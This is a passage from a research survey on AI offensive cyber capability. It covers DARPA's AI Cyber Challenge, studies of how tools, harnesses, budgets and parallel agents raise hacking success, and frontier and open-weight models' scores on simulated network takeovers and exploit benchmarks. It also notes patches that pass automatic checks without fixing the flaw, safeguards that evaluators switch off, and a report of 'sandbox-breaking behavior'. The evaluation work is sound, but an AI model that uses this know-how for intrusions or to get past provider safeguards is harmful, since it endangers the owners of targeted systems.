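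To estimate what the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this difference. They could not trace each discovery to a component because the competition's logs were incomplete, but the fourth-placed system supports their conclusion. That system added almost nothing to basic fuzzing except language models, and it found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not.

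### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking, rather than technical sophistication. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, but most of the gap opened after the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped working partway through the round. Another system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its chance at patching points because of a bug in its own submission software.

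Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before accuracy penalties, but only 32% of its counted patches were correct, and the deduction dropped it to third place, behind Trail of Bits in second.

The study also tested how hard the repairs were. Its researchers gave Claude Code, running a model from February 2025, a proof of each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and asked it for a patch. It succeeded on 33. They infer that a system using only basic techniques, but using them reliably, could have finished in the top three. Their test was easier than the competition, since Claude Code did not have to find the flaws or manage dozens of tasks at once. Several finalists failed at those parts, which is largely the researchers' point. The researchers include members of competing teams and of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the event, so they had excellent access but also a stake in the conclusions.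 Still, the records of systems shutting down make a different explanation for the failures unlikely.

The scores are therefore better evidence about how whole systems perform when left alone for six days, and a poor guide to what each team's models could do. An attacker running an unattended operation would face some of the same engineering problems, but could usually step in when something broke.

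Patches were a weakness throughout. Of 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, or blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. Others changed what the program did. One patch from the study's tests fixed a flaw in software that unpacks compressed archives but also rewrote links inside the archive that it should only have checked. Among the finalists that submitted more than a handful of patches, patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

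In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six recent vulnerabilities. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reports that both had a low rate of complete, harmless repairs. The researchers chose serious and complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incorrect information, so the result doesn't predict performance on routine bugs. It does suggest that people still need to review patches that pass their tests.

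### From the competition to real projects

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, and all seven did. But in March 2026 Chin and colleagues described all seven as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had shut down, and the winning one needed more than 20 virtual machines. This verdict is a little harsh, since the paper notes that several teams had published versions or instructions for local use, and Trail of Bits had one that ran on a laptop. The researchers, most of them from Team Atlanta's home university, built a common platform for such systems and moved the winning system onto it, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects.

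DARPA and its health counterpart had also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. These results are more relevant to everyday security than those of the final, because nobody had planted the flaws. However, they are weaker evidence that the systems can work autonomously, because the teams proposed which projects to examine and dealt with the maintainers themselves. The teams had also adapted their systems to write readable reports.

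Some teams continued their work after the competition. Woeste reports that the fourth-placed system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and repaired 36. Repairs can lag behind discoveries because someone has to check and accept each one.

Operators of critical infrastructure, the group DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to take part. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, and others were interested but could not get permission. In September 2026, DARPA itself chose Xint, the company named after Theori's system, to look for vulnerabilities in messaging applications used in military communications, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications*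 (2026).

### What a defensive contest says about attack

Attackers and defenders can both use a search for vulnerabilities, so the competition is direct evidence about one part of offence. Each proof is an input that triggers the flaw, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a written warning.

Breaking into a system usually takes more than crashing a program. The attacker has to make the program do something specific, such as run the attacker's code or reveal a file. The competition awarded no points for that, so its results don't show how many of the 54 planted flaws the systems could have exploited. Later systems have gone further, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes one that assesses whether flaws can be exploited, as well as finding and patching them. The contest also had no live network, no defenders and none of the later stages of an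 intrusion. The competing systems started with the full source code and ready-made ways to feed input to each program. Attackers also have the source code of open-source software, but they often lack it for commercial products.

In other ways an attacker's job is easier than the one DARPA set. An attacker doesn't have to repair anything or avoid annoying maintainers with false reports, and may need only one useful flaw, while a defender has to look everywhere. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that this difference could grow if the best AI remains expensive to run, because defenders may not be able to afford it for all their software, while attackers can concentrate on one part. Open-source software partly offsets this, since one repair can protect everyone who uses the code.

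A patch protects users only after they install it. The 45 minutes DARPA measured ended when a system submitted its patch. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, said at the award ceremony that patching a vulnerability in health care takes an average of 491 days. In the meantime, attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw. Writing patches faster won't help a hospital much if installing them takes more than a year.

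Releasing the systems raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of their design could help people build malicious tools, but argue that the benefit to defenders is greater because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. This holds only if defenders use the repairs, and an open-source licence doesn't prevent anyone from running only the part that finds flaws.

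The release probably helped attackers less than it first appears. Skilled attackers already had fuzzers and could use language models, and they would have found the finalists' systems as hard to run as anyone else would. Almost all the systems depended on commercial models, whose providers can refuse requests or close accounts. Only one team used an open-weight model that it had trained further for the task. The providers' controls will give less protection as open-weight models improve.

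## How does access to tools change what a model can do in a cyber operation?

The AI Cyber Challenge compared complete systems, each with its own mixture of models, older tools and engineering, so researchers cannot tell from its scores what tool access alone contributed. To learn that, they have to keep the tasks the same and change the tools.

Tool access could help an intruder in at least four ways. A model that can run code can test its guesses, one that can browse can look up facts newer than its training, and one with memory can keep a long task going. Software can also start many copies of the same agent to make repeated attempts. Researchers have measured the effect of repeated attempts directly and have some good comparisons for running code. The evidence on memory is mostly indirect, and the case for browsing still relies mostly on argument.

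Most of the tests use capture-the-flag tasks, staged security puzzles that a person or agent solves by retrieving a hidden string of text.

### RAND's novices and RAND's agent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical training. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete break-in. Half could consult chatbots running leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half had no AI.

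On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that the chatbots helped people get started more than finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages.

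RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

This contrast is striking, but the models changed as well as their access to tools. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, months after the models in the trial. To separate the effect of tools from the effect of newer models, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents or give participants the 2026 models as chatbots. At least once, an agent also used progress that a different model had left in the target system, which saved time and money.

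The title also slightly overstates what the experiment showed, since RAND's researchers operated the agent and no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. The simple prompts make that plausible, but a trial with novices would be better evidence.

### When the person is the slow part

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison of chatbot users and agents. The researchers held a 24-hour university competition with 17 newly written tasks, so no solutions were in circulation. Forty-one of the competitors joined the study and could consult a chat assistant. The researchers gave the same tasks to autonomous agents running three Claude models that were available to the participants.

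The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. After reading 2,299 chat messages, Tang and colleagues concluded that the participants often held the model back by writing vague prompts or leaving out information it needed. Some of the less experienced participants kept asking again, hoping for a better answer. An agent avoids some of these problems because it sees the full output of each command and writes its own next request.

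The agent still did better with human help. When its developers returned to the five tasks it had failed and gave it occasional guidance, it solved two more and moved into first place. In one of these tasks, the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display, which its sandbox did not have. A person told it to stop and examine the program's code instead.

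The security training company Hack The Box found a similar advantage for AI in a larger competition. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the 120 teams using agents solved at least one task, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams, as in RAND's trial. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those with agents may have differed in other ways.

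### Running code

An agent can test its ideas about where a flaw lies, just as it tested its repair of the login code. Testing works unusually well in computer security because it is often obvious whether an attempt succeeded, for example whether an intruder gained access.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Princeton University researchers, varied, among other things, the number of cycles an agent could run. The agent used an open-weight model from 2024. When the limit was raised from 10 cycles to 30, the agent solved significantly more capture-the-flag tasks, but each additional cycle helped less than the one before. Sometimes the agent repeated the same command until it ran out of cycles.

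XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems), compared how much agents benefit from reading a website's source code and from interacting with the running site. An agent can use the running site to confirm flaws that the code may only suggest. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), XBOW reports that live interaction mattered more. GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than the older GPT-5 with it. That comparison changes the model as well as the information, but XBOW also found that Claude Mythos Preview did much worse when it lost access to the live site.

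A vendor ran this test on the kind of work it does itself, but the result is consistent with the AI Cyber Challenge, where systems had to prove each flaw by making a program fail.

An agent can take many actions without making progress. SC Media describes one that investigated suspicious activity on a cloud computer for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding the cause. A human analyst found the cause in about five minutes by searching more broadly. An agent can test a guess quickly, but this is of little use if it keeps testing variations of the wrong guess.

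### Browsing for newer facts

A model's training does not cover vulnerabilities discovered after it ends. With a browser, an agent could read the public notice about a new flaw, learn which software it affects, and look for systems that still lack the fix.

Nobody seems to have measured how much browsing adds in a cyber operation. Wei and colleagues say a real attacker could add it to their agent, but they did not test it. The closest evidence from the university competition involves downloading a file rather than looking up information. A firewall blocked the agent from downloading a file it needed, and it solved the task only after a person gave it the file and some advice.

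The effect of tools is difficult to measure because the solutions to many public tests are online, so an agent with a search engine might find the answer instead of working it out. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, faced this problem in a test of defensive skills that included web searches. They limited each question to five searches and filtered out published solutions. They also gave models the questions without any tools, and some could still answer a substantial number, presumably because the answers were in their training data. Testing models on new vulnerabilities, with and without a browser, would give clearer evidence of how much web access helps.

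### Memory and long tasks

An intrusion can take days, and an agent has to keep track of which machines it has examined and what it has tried. Wei and colleagues found that the limited context window hindered their agent on longer runs. In the university competition, the weakest model sometimes reread the task and started over, discarding its progress.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) introduced a harness called ARTEMIS, whose agents could work for more than ten hours. Agents in the other harnesses in the study could not work continuously for that long, and they mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanning program could detect. ARTEMIS did significantly better, but it submitted more false reports than the human professionals.

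None of these studies varied memory alone. ARTEMIS also differed from its rivals in other ways, so its results support the argument about memory but don't show how large the effect is. Memory can also exist outside the harness. The RAND agent that benefited from a different model's work had no record of that work, but the changes the other model had made remained in the target system.

### Repeated attempts and parallel copies

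An agent that fails can start again, or several copies can try at once. The usual measure is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues ran their agent 12 times on each task. If *c* of those runs succeeded, they estimated the probability as

1 − C(12 − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(12, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible selections in which every run failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of its 12 runs. One attempt has a 25% chance of success, and five attempts have an 84% chance. If it fails all 12 times, the estimate stays at zero for any number of attempts. Repetition therefore helps most on tasks that the model can already do occasionally, which is one reason the gains shrink as attempts accumulate.

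The study's main result is that an agent's performance rose by more than 40% within a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The baseline agent solved 58% of 36 tasks from a competition for secondary school students, so this relative gain brought the success rate to at least 81%. The researchers tested five ways to use the computing time, including more attempts, longer attempts and further training on the agent's own successes. The agent had no help from a person or a stronger model.

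Part of the gain comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline counts one attempt and the improved figure can count several. Counting several may be fair when assessing the risk from an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. However, the best of the five methods did better than repetition alone, so evaluators who only repeat their tests may still underestimate what an agent can do.

Whether an attacker can try again depends on the target. Someone with a copy of a program can restart it indefinitely without anyone else noticing. A live website may lock an account or block a visitor after several failures, so the attacker may have only one good chance. Wei and colleagues found the largest gains where the agent could restart. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to help more with finding flaws in downloaded software than with moving through a defended network.

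Newer models also benefit from larger budgets, but not equally. Kassianik and colleagues tested several on Cybench, a set of 39 tasks from four security competitions, using the same harness and three runs per task. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at the higher limit, but had usually succeeded before spending $0.80. On the defensive test, where agents investigated records of past intrusions, doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The stronger performers on that test chose their searches well rather than running more of them.

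Parallel copies can also cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and shared their findings in a forum. The agents found 266 vulnerabilities when running Mythos Preview. Independent agents running the same model found 21, using about a quarter as much text. Much of the difference arose because the independent agents were told to search only each project's core code, while about half of the group's discoveries were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods used a similar amount of text per vulnerability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of a larger search than for cooperation making each agent more efficient.

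Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their software project. If one copy overlooks a flaw, the others may well overlook it too, so a hundred agents are less useful than a hundred independent researchers. Still, the cooperating and the independent agents found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so giving copies different instructions can make their searches less alike.

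### The same model in different harnesses

The university competition gives the clearest evidence on harnesses in security work, because Tang and colleagues combined four of them with three models. Each combination had up to three attempts at every task. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 17, were:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
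| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved four times as many tasks with the best harness as with the worst. The top two harnesses let the model use a command line freely, while the others gave it a narrower set of tools. This is probably the most direct evidence that broader tool access helps a capable model with security tasks, though the harnesses also differed in how they planned long jobs.

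Measured by average success rate, the harness mattered about as much as the model in Tang and colleagues' results, although they call the model "the dominant bottleneck". Averaged across the models, the success rate ranged from 12% in the weakest harness to 49% in the strongest. Averaged across the harnesses, it ranged from 15% with the weakest model to 49% with the strongest. The results do support a narrower claim about Haiku 3.5, which never solved more than three tasks in any harness.

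In research on ordinary programming tasks, the harness had less effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three harnesses and three open-weight models on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The three models were all recent and strong, which left less variation for the model to explain. The harness had more effect on text use, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that text use differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points.

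Older coding models depended more on their harnesses than newer ones do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on one benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Cochise* (2026) describes a similar trend in penetration testing, where researchers have replaced complicated early harnesses with simpler ones around better models.

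This seems to contradict the university competition, where the stronger models' results varied most between harnesses. The explanation may be that a harness matters most when tasks are difficult but possible for the model. Haiku 3.5 could do few of the competition tasks in any harness, and the latest coding models can do most of their benchmark in every harness. If so, harnesses will still matter for the hardest cyber operations after they stop making much difference to easy ones.

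There is also no single best harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested several on general computer work and found that the best one for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to the next.

### Can a cheaper model catch up?

Several 2026 reports say that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, but many of them come from companies that sell harnesses or security products. If they are right, restricting access to the strongest models will protect people less.

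Aspen Digital cites two attempts to match Mythos Preview. The researcher Niels Provos used a harness with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce some of Mythos's findings. Aisle, a vendor, says its harnesses with widely available models can match or exceed the number of flaws Mythos found in some open-source projects. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller model needed more scaffolding but was "just as good". These results are encouraging for defenders who cannot get Mythos, but reproducing a known finding can be much easier than making it, because the searcher already knows there is something to find.

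Other vendors make a more general case for harnesses. In CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, Cato Networks reports that GPT-5.5 models in its harness completed whole attacks on a simulated company network in six scenarios, in as little as 40 minutes. The company credits the harness with much of this success, but without results for the same models in an ordinary harness, the experiment doesn't show how much Cato's harness contributed.

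The vendors Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on investigation and vulnerability discovery. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the model performed on par with leading American models and costs about half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

Independent tests support a weaker version of these claims. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allowed every model five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it lagged by up to seven months, so it was close to the frontier but probably not level with it. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI says it made no special effort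 to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be somewhat better than these results suggest.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run at the higher budget, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. It cost $1.45 per solved task, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.16. At the lower budget, DeepSeek's cost fell to $1.03 per solved task, but it solved fewer tasks. Its advantage for an attacker may be that it never refused, whereas GPT-5.5 refused in 7 of its 117 runs.

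Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, told CyberScoop that cheap models now benefit from extra time because they can stay on task. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model attempting a long task would "just get lost". Cheap agents have therefore improved partly because the models themselves have improved.

### Is the model or the system the unit of risk?

Comparisons of harnesses support the claim that people should assess the whole system. A model that solves 3 tasks in one harness and 12 in another has no single level of hacking skill. Results also depend on the budget, the number of attempts, any human help and the provider's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before making any tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues rightly treat that score as evidence about the safeguards, not the model's ability.

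An assessment still has to account for the model, because better models achieve more in the same harness. In Anthropic's group of cooperating agents, Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, compared with Mythos Preview's 266. In the coding survey, changing the model within one harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. ARTEMIS's performance also differed significantly between two models, and *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* attributes the gap to the models' strength.

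Harnesses alone also do not easily explain progress over time. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months. AISI held the token limit constant, so larger token budgets did not contribute to this trend, though better harnesses may have.

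Which system to assess depends on the decision being made. A hospital choosing an agent can test the exact system it will install, including the permissions and the sandbox. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate what it could do in the best system someone is likely to build, because customers will put it into harnesses that do not exist yet. For an open-weight model, the estimate has to cover versions that other people have trained further, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if the estimate proves too low.

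A test with one harness, one attempt and a small budget therefore gives only a minimum for what a model can do, and sometimes a very low one. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding attempts and lengthening runs until the results stop improving, and show that they have done so. Of the seven earlier evaluations they reviewed, only the British and American AI safety institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model had examined both the number of attempts and the length of runs.

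## How far do frontier models get in tests of hacking skill?

The strongest models can now take over a small simulated company network on their own and turn many known flaws in a major browser's code into working exploits. They fail more often against up-to-date real systems, and in the best-known tests nobody tries to stop them. How far these results apply to real attacks depends on the tasks in each test.

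### From exam questions to live systems

The simplest tests are questions, such as how a type of attack works or where the flaw is in a few lines of code. These measure knowledge, and a model can do well without tools, so a high score is weak evidence that it could carry out the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with this kind of chat-based testing in 2023 and built harder tests as models improved, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

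Capture-the-flag tasks require a model to act, and finding the hidden text proves that it succeeded. But each task usually covers a single skill, and the person who wrote it has made sure that a solution exists.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. The best result on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it. Irregular also keeps a private set of tasks so that solutions do not end up in training data. On the hardest of these, leading models scored almost nothing until mid-2025 and about 60% a few months later. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 against human teams in one of that year's hardest hacking competitions, where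 it finished 25th, one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

Other tests use real software with vulnerabilities that its maintainers have already fixed. The model must find the flaw or, if the evaluators reveal it, write an exploit. According to CAISI (2026), the ExploitBench test uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It gives credit for each stage of progress, from crashing V8 to running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic describes a larger test, ExploitGym, built on 898 fixed vulnerabilities from many projects. These tasks are closer to an attacker's work than puzzles are, but descriptions of the flaws are public, and a model may have read them during training.

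Cyber ranges test whether an agent can link many steps. Their designers build a simulated network with a route through it, and the agent has to find the route, remember what it has learned and recover from its mistakes.

The most realistic tests are authorised attacks on real systems, such as the one that compared the ARTEMIS agents with human professionals. Success in such a test is strong evidence, but it is hard to compare with other results. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that these results depend on timing, the choice of target and luck, and that once someone reports a flaw, no other model can discover it afresh. Irregular therefore runs real phones, databases and other products in its laboratory, where every model starts from the same position.

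### Thirty-two steps to take over a network

AISI's two cyber ranges provide the longest public record of progress on whole attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the first results. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The other, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs machinery in factories and power plants.

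The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and limited the number of tokens each attempt could use. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single attempt by any model reached 22 steps.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16. Each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers found no sign of levelling off within the budgets they tried. If that pattern continued, another six steps would take a billion tokens. This matters for security because an attacker needs more money to use a larger budget, but no extra skill.

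Progress on the industrial system was much slower. The most recent models were the first to complete any of the seven steps reliably, but they averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past three.

The average number of steps completed can overstate how close a model is to finishing an attack. TechInformed notes that the later steps on the company network take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The best attempt in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

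### The first models to finish

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the company network from start to finish. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, matching the best attempt in the earlier study. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks; before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

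Mythos Preview did not finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office systems, so its failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment and is weak evidence that factories and power plants are safe from it.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the company network. On the expert-level tasks, it averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Mythos Preview figure is 4.4 points lower than the one AISI published earlier. GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead is smaller than that difference, so the two models were about level on this test.

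Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were further apart at writing exploits. The research group Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better, but that many of the tests people first used to compare them were too easy to show the difference, because both models scored close to the maximum. The skill appeared suddenly. In an experiment by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment.

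The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers cannot avoid them just by leaving hacking out of a model's training. The pace has also been hard to predict. In February, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time of cyber tasks to 4.7 months, from eight months the previous November. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend implied. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

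### An open-weight model on the same network

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model took over the company network in 1 of 10 attempts. CAISI describes it as significantly weaker than the leading American models. Still, the result meant that a model anyone could download was able to attack a small, poorly defended network without human guidance, once it had access.

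These are the published results for that network. GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens, and the others had up to 100 million.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
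| Leading US models, as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. AISI found a similar lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, mostly for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker with Kimi K3 would therefore have had more success against networks with easy openings than against a well-maintained browser.

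CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the evaluators could run, so the estimate of its overall cyber skill is based on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

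### Developers' own scores

By 1 September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have learned about the flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra was again much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at running code of its choice, and it produced far less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

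OpenAI combined these results with tests led by human experts, in which Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The company concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber skill in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

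- find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for power can help sell a model. But this conclusion also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and to limit access to the most advanced cyber features. The published scores show what Astra can do with access to those features, which is more than an ordinary customer would get.

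Anthropic separates access in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, announced on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A score for Mythos 5.2 is therefore the best guide to what Fable 5.2 could do if someone got around its safeguards.

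In Anthropic's main new test, models try to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5.2 found 10% more of the vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 and missed 44% fewer (about 190 compared with about 342). When scores are close to the maximum, the number of misses gives a better idea of the difference between models.

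All these vulnerabilities were public, so the test has the weakness that OpenAI worried about with ExploitBench. A model that has read about a flaw may recognise it without being able to discover it. Memory is less likely to explain the whole gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, because they come from the same company and probably learned from similar material.

### Real products in a laboratory

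Most challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber do not use planted or published flaws. Each challenge specifies a real system, a goal such as reading a protected file, and a starting position, which includes the agent's tools and budget. The agent has to find its own route to the goal. If it succeeds, it obtains a hidden value that it could not have seen otherwise.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. In one kind of phone challenge, it installs an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if an agent with access only to the browser mentions the name, it has probably found a security flaw, even if it never reaches its goal.

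Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

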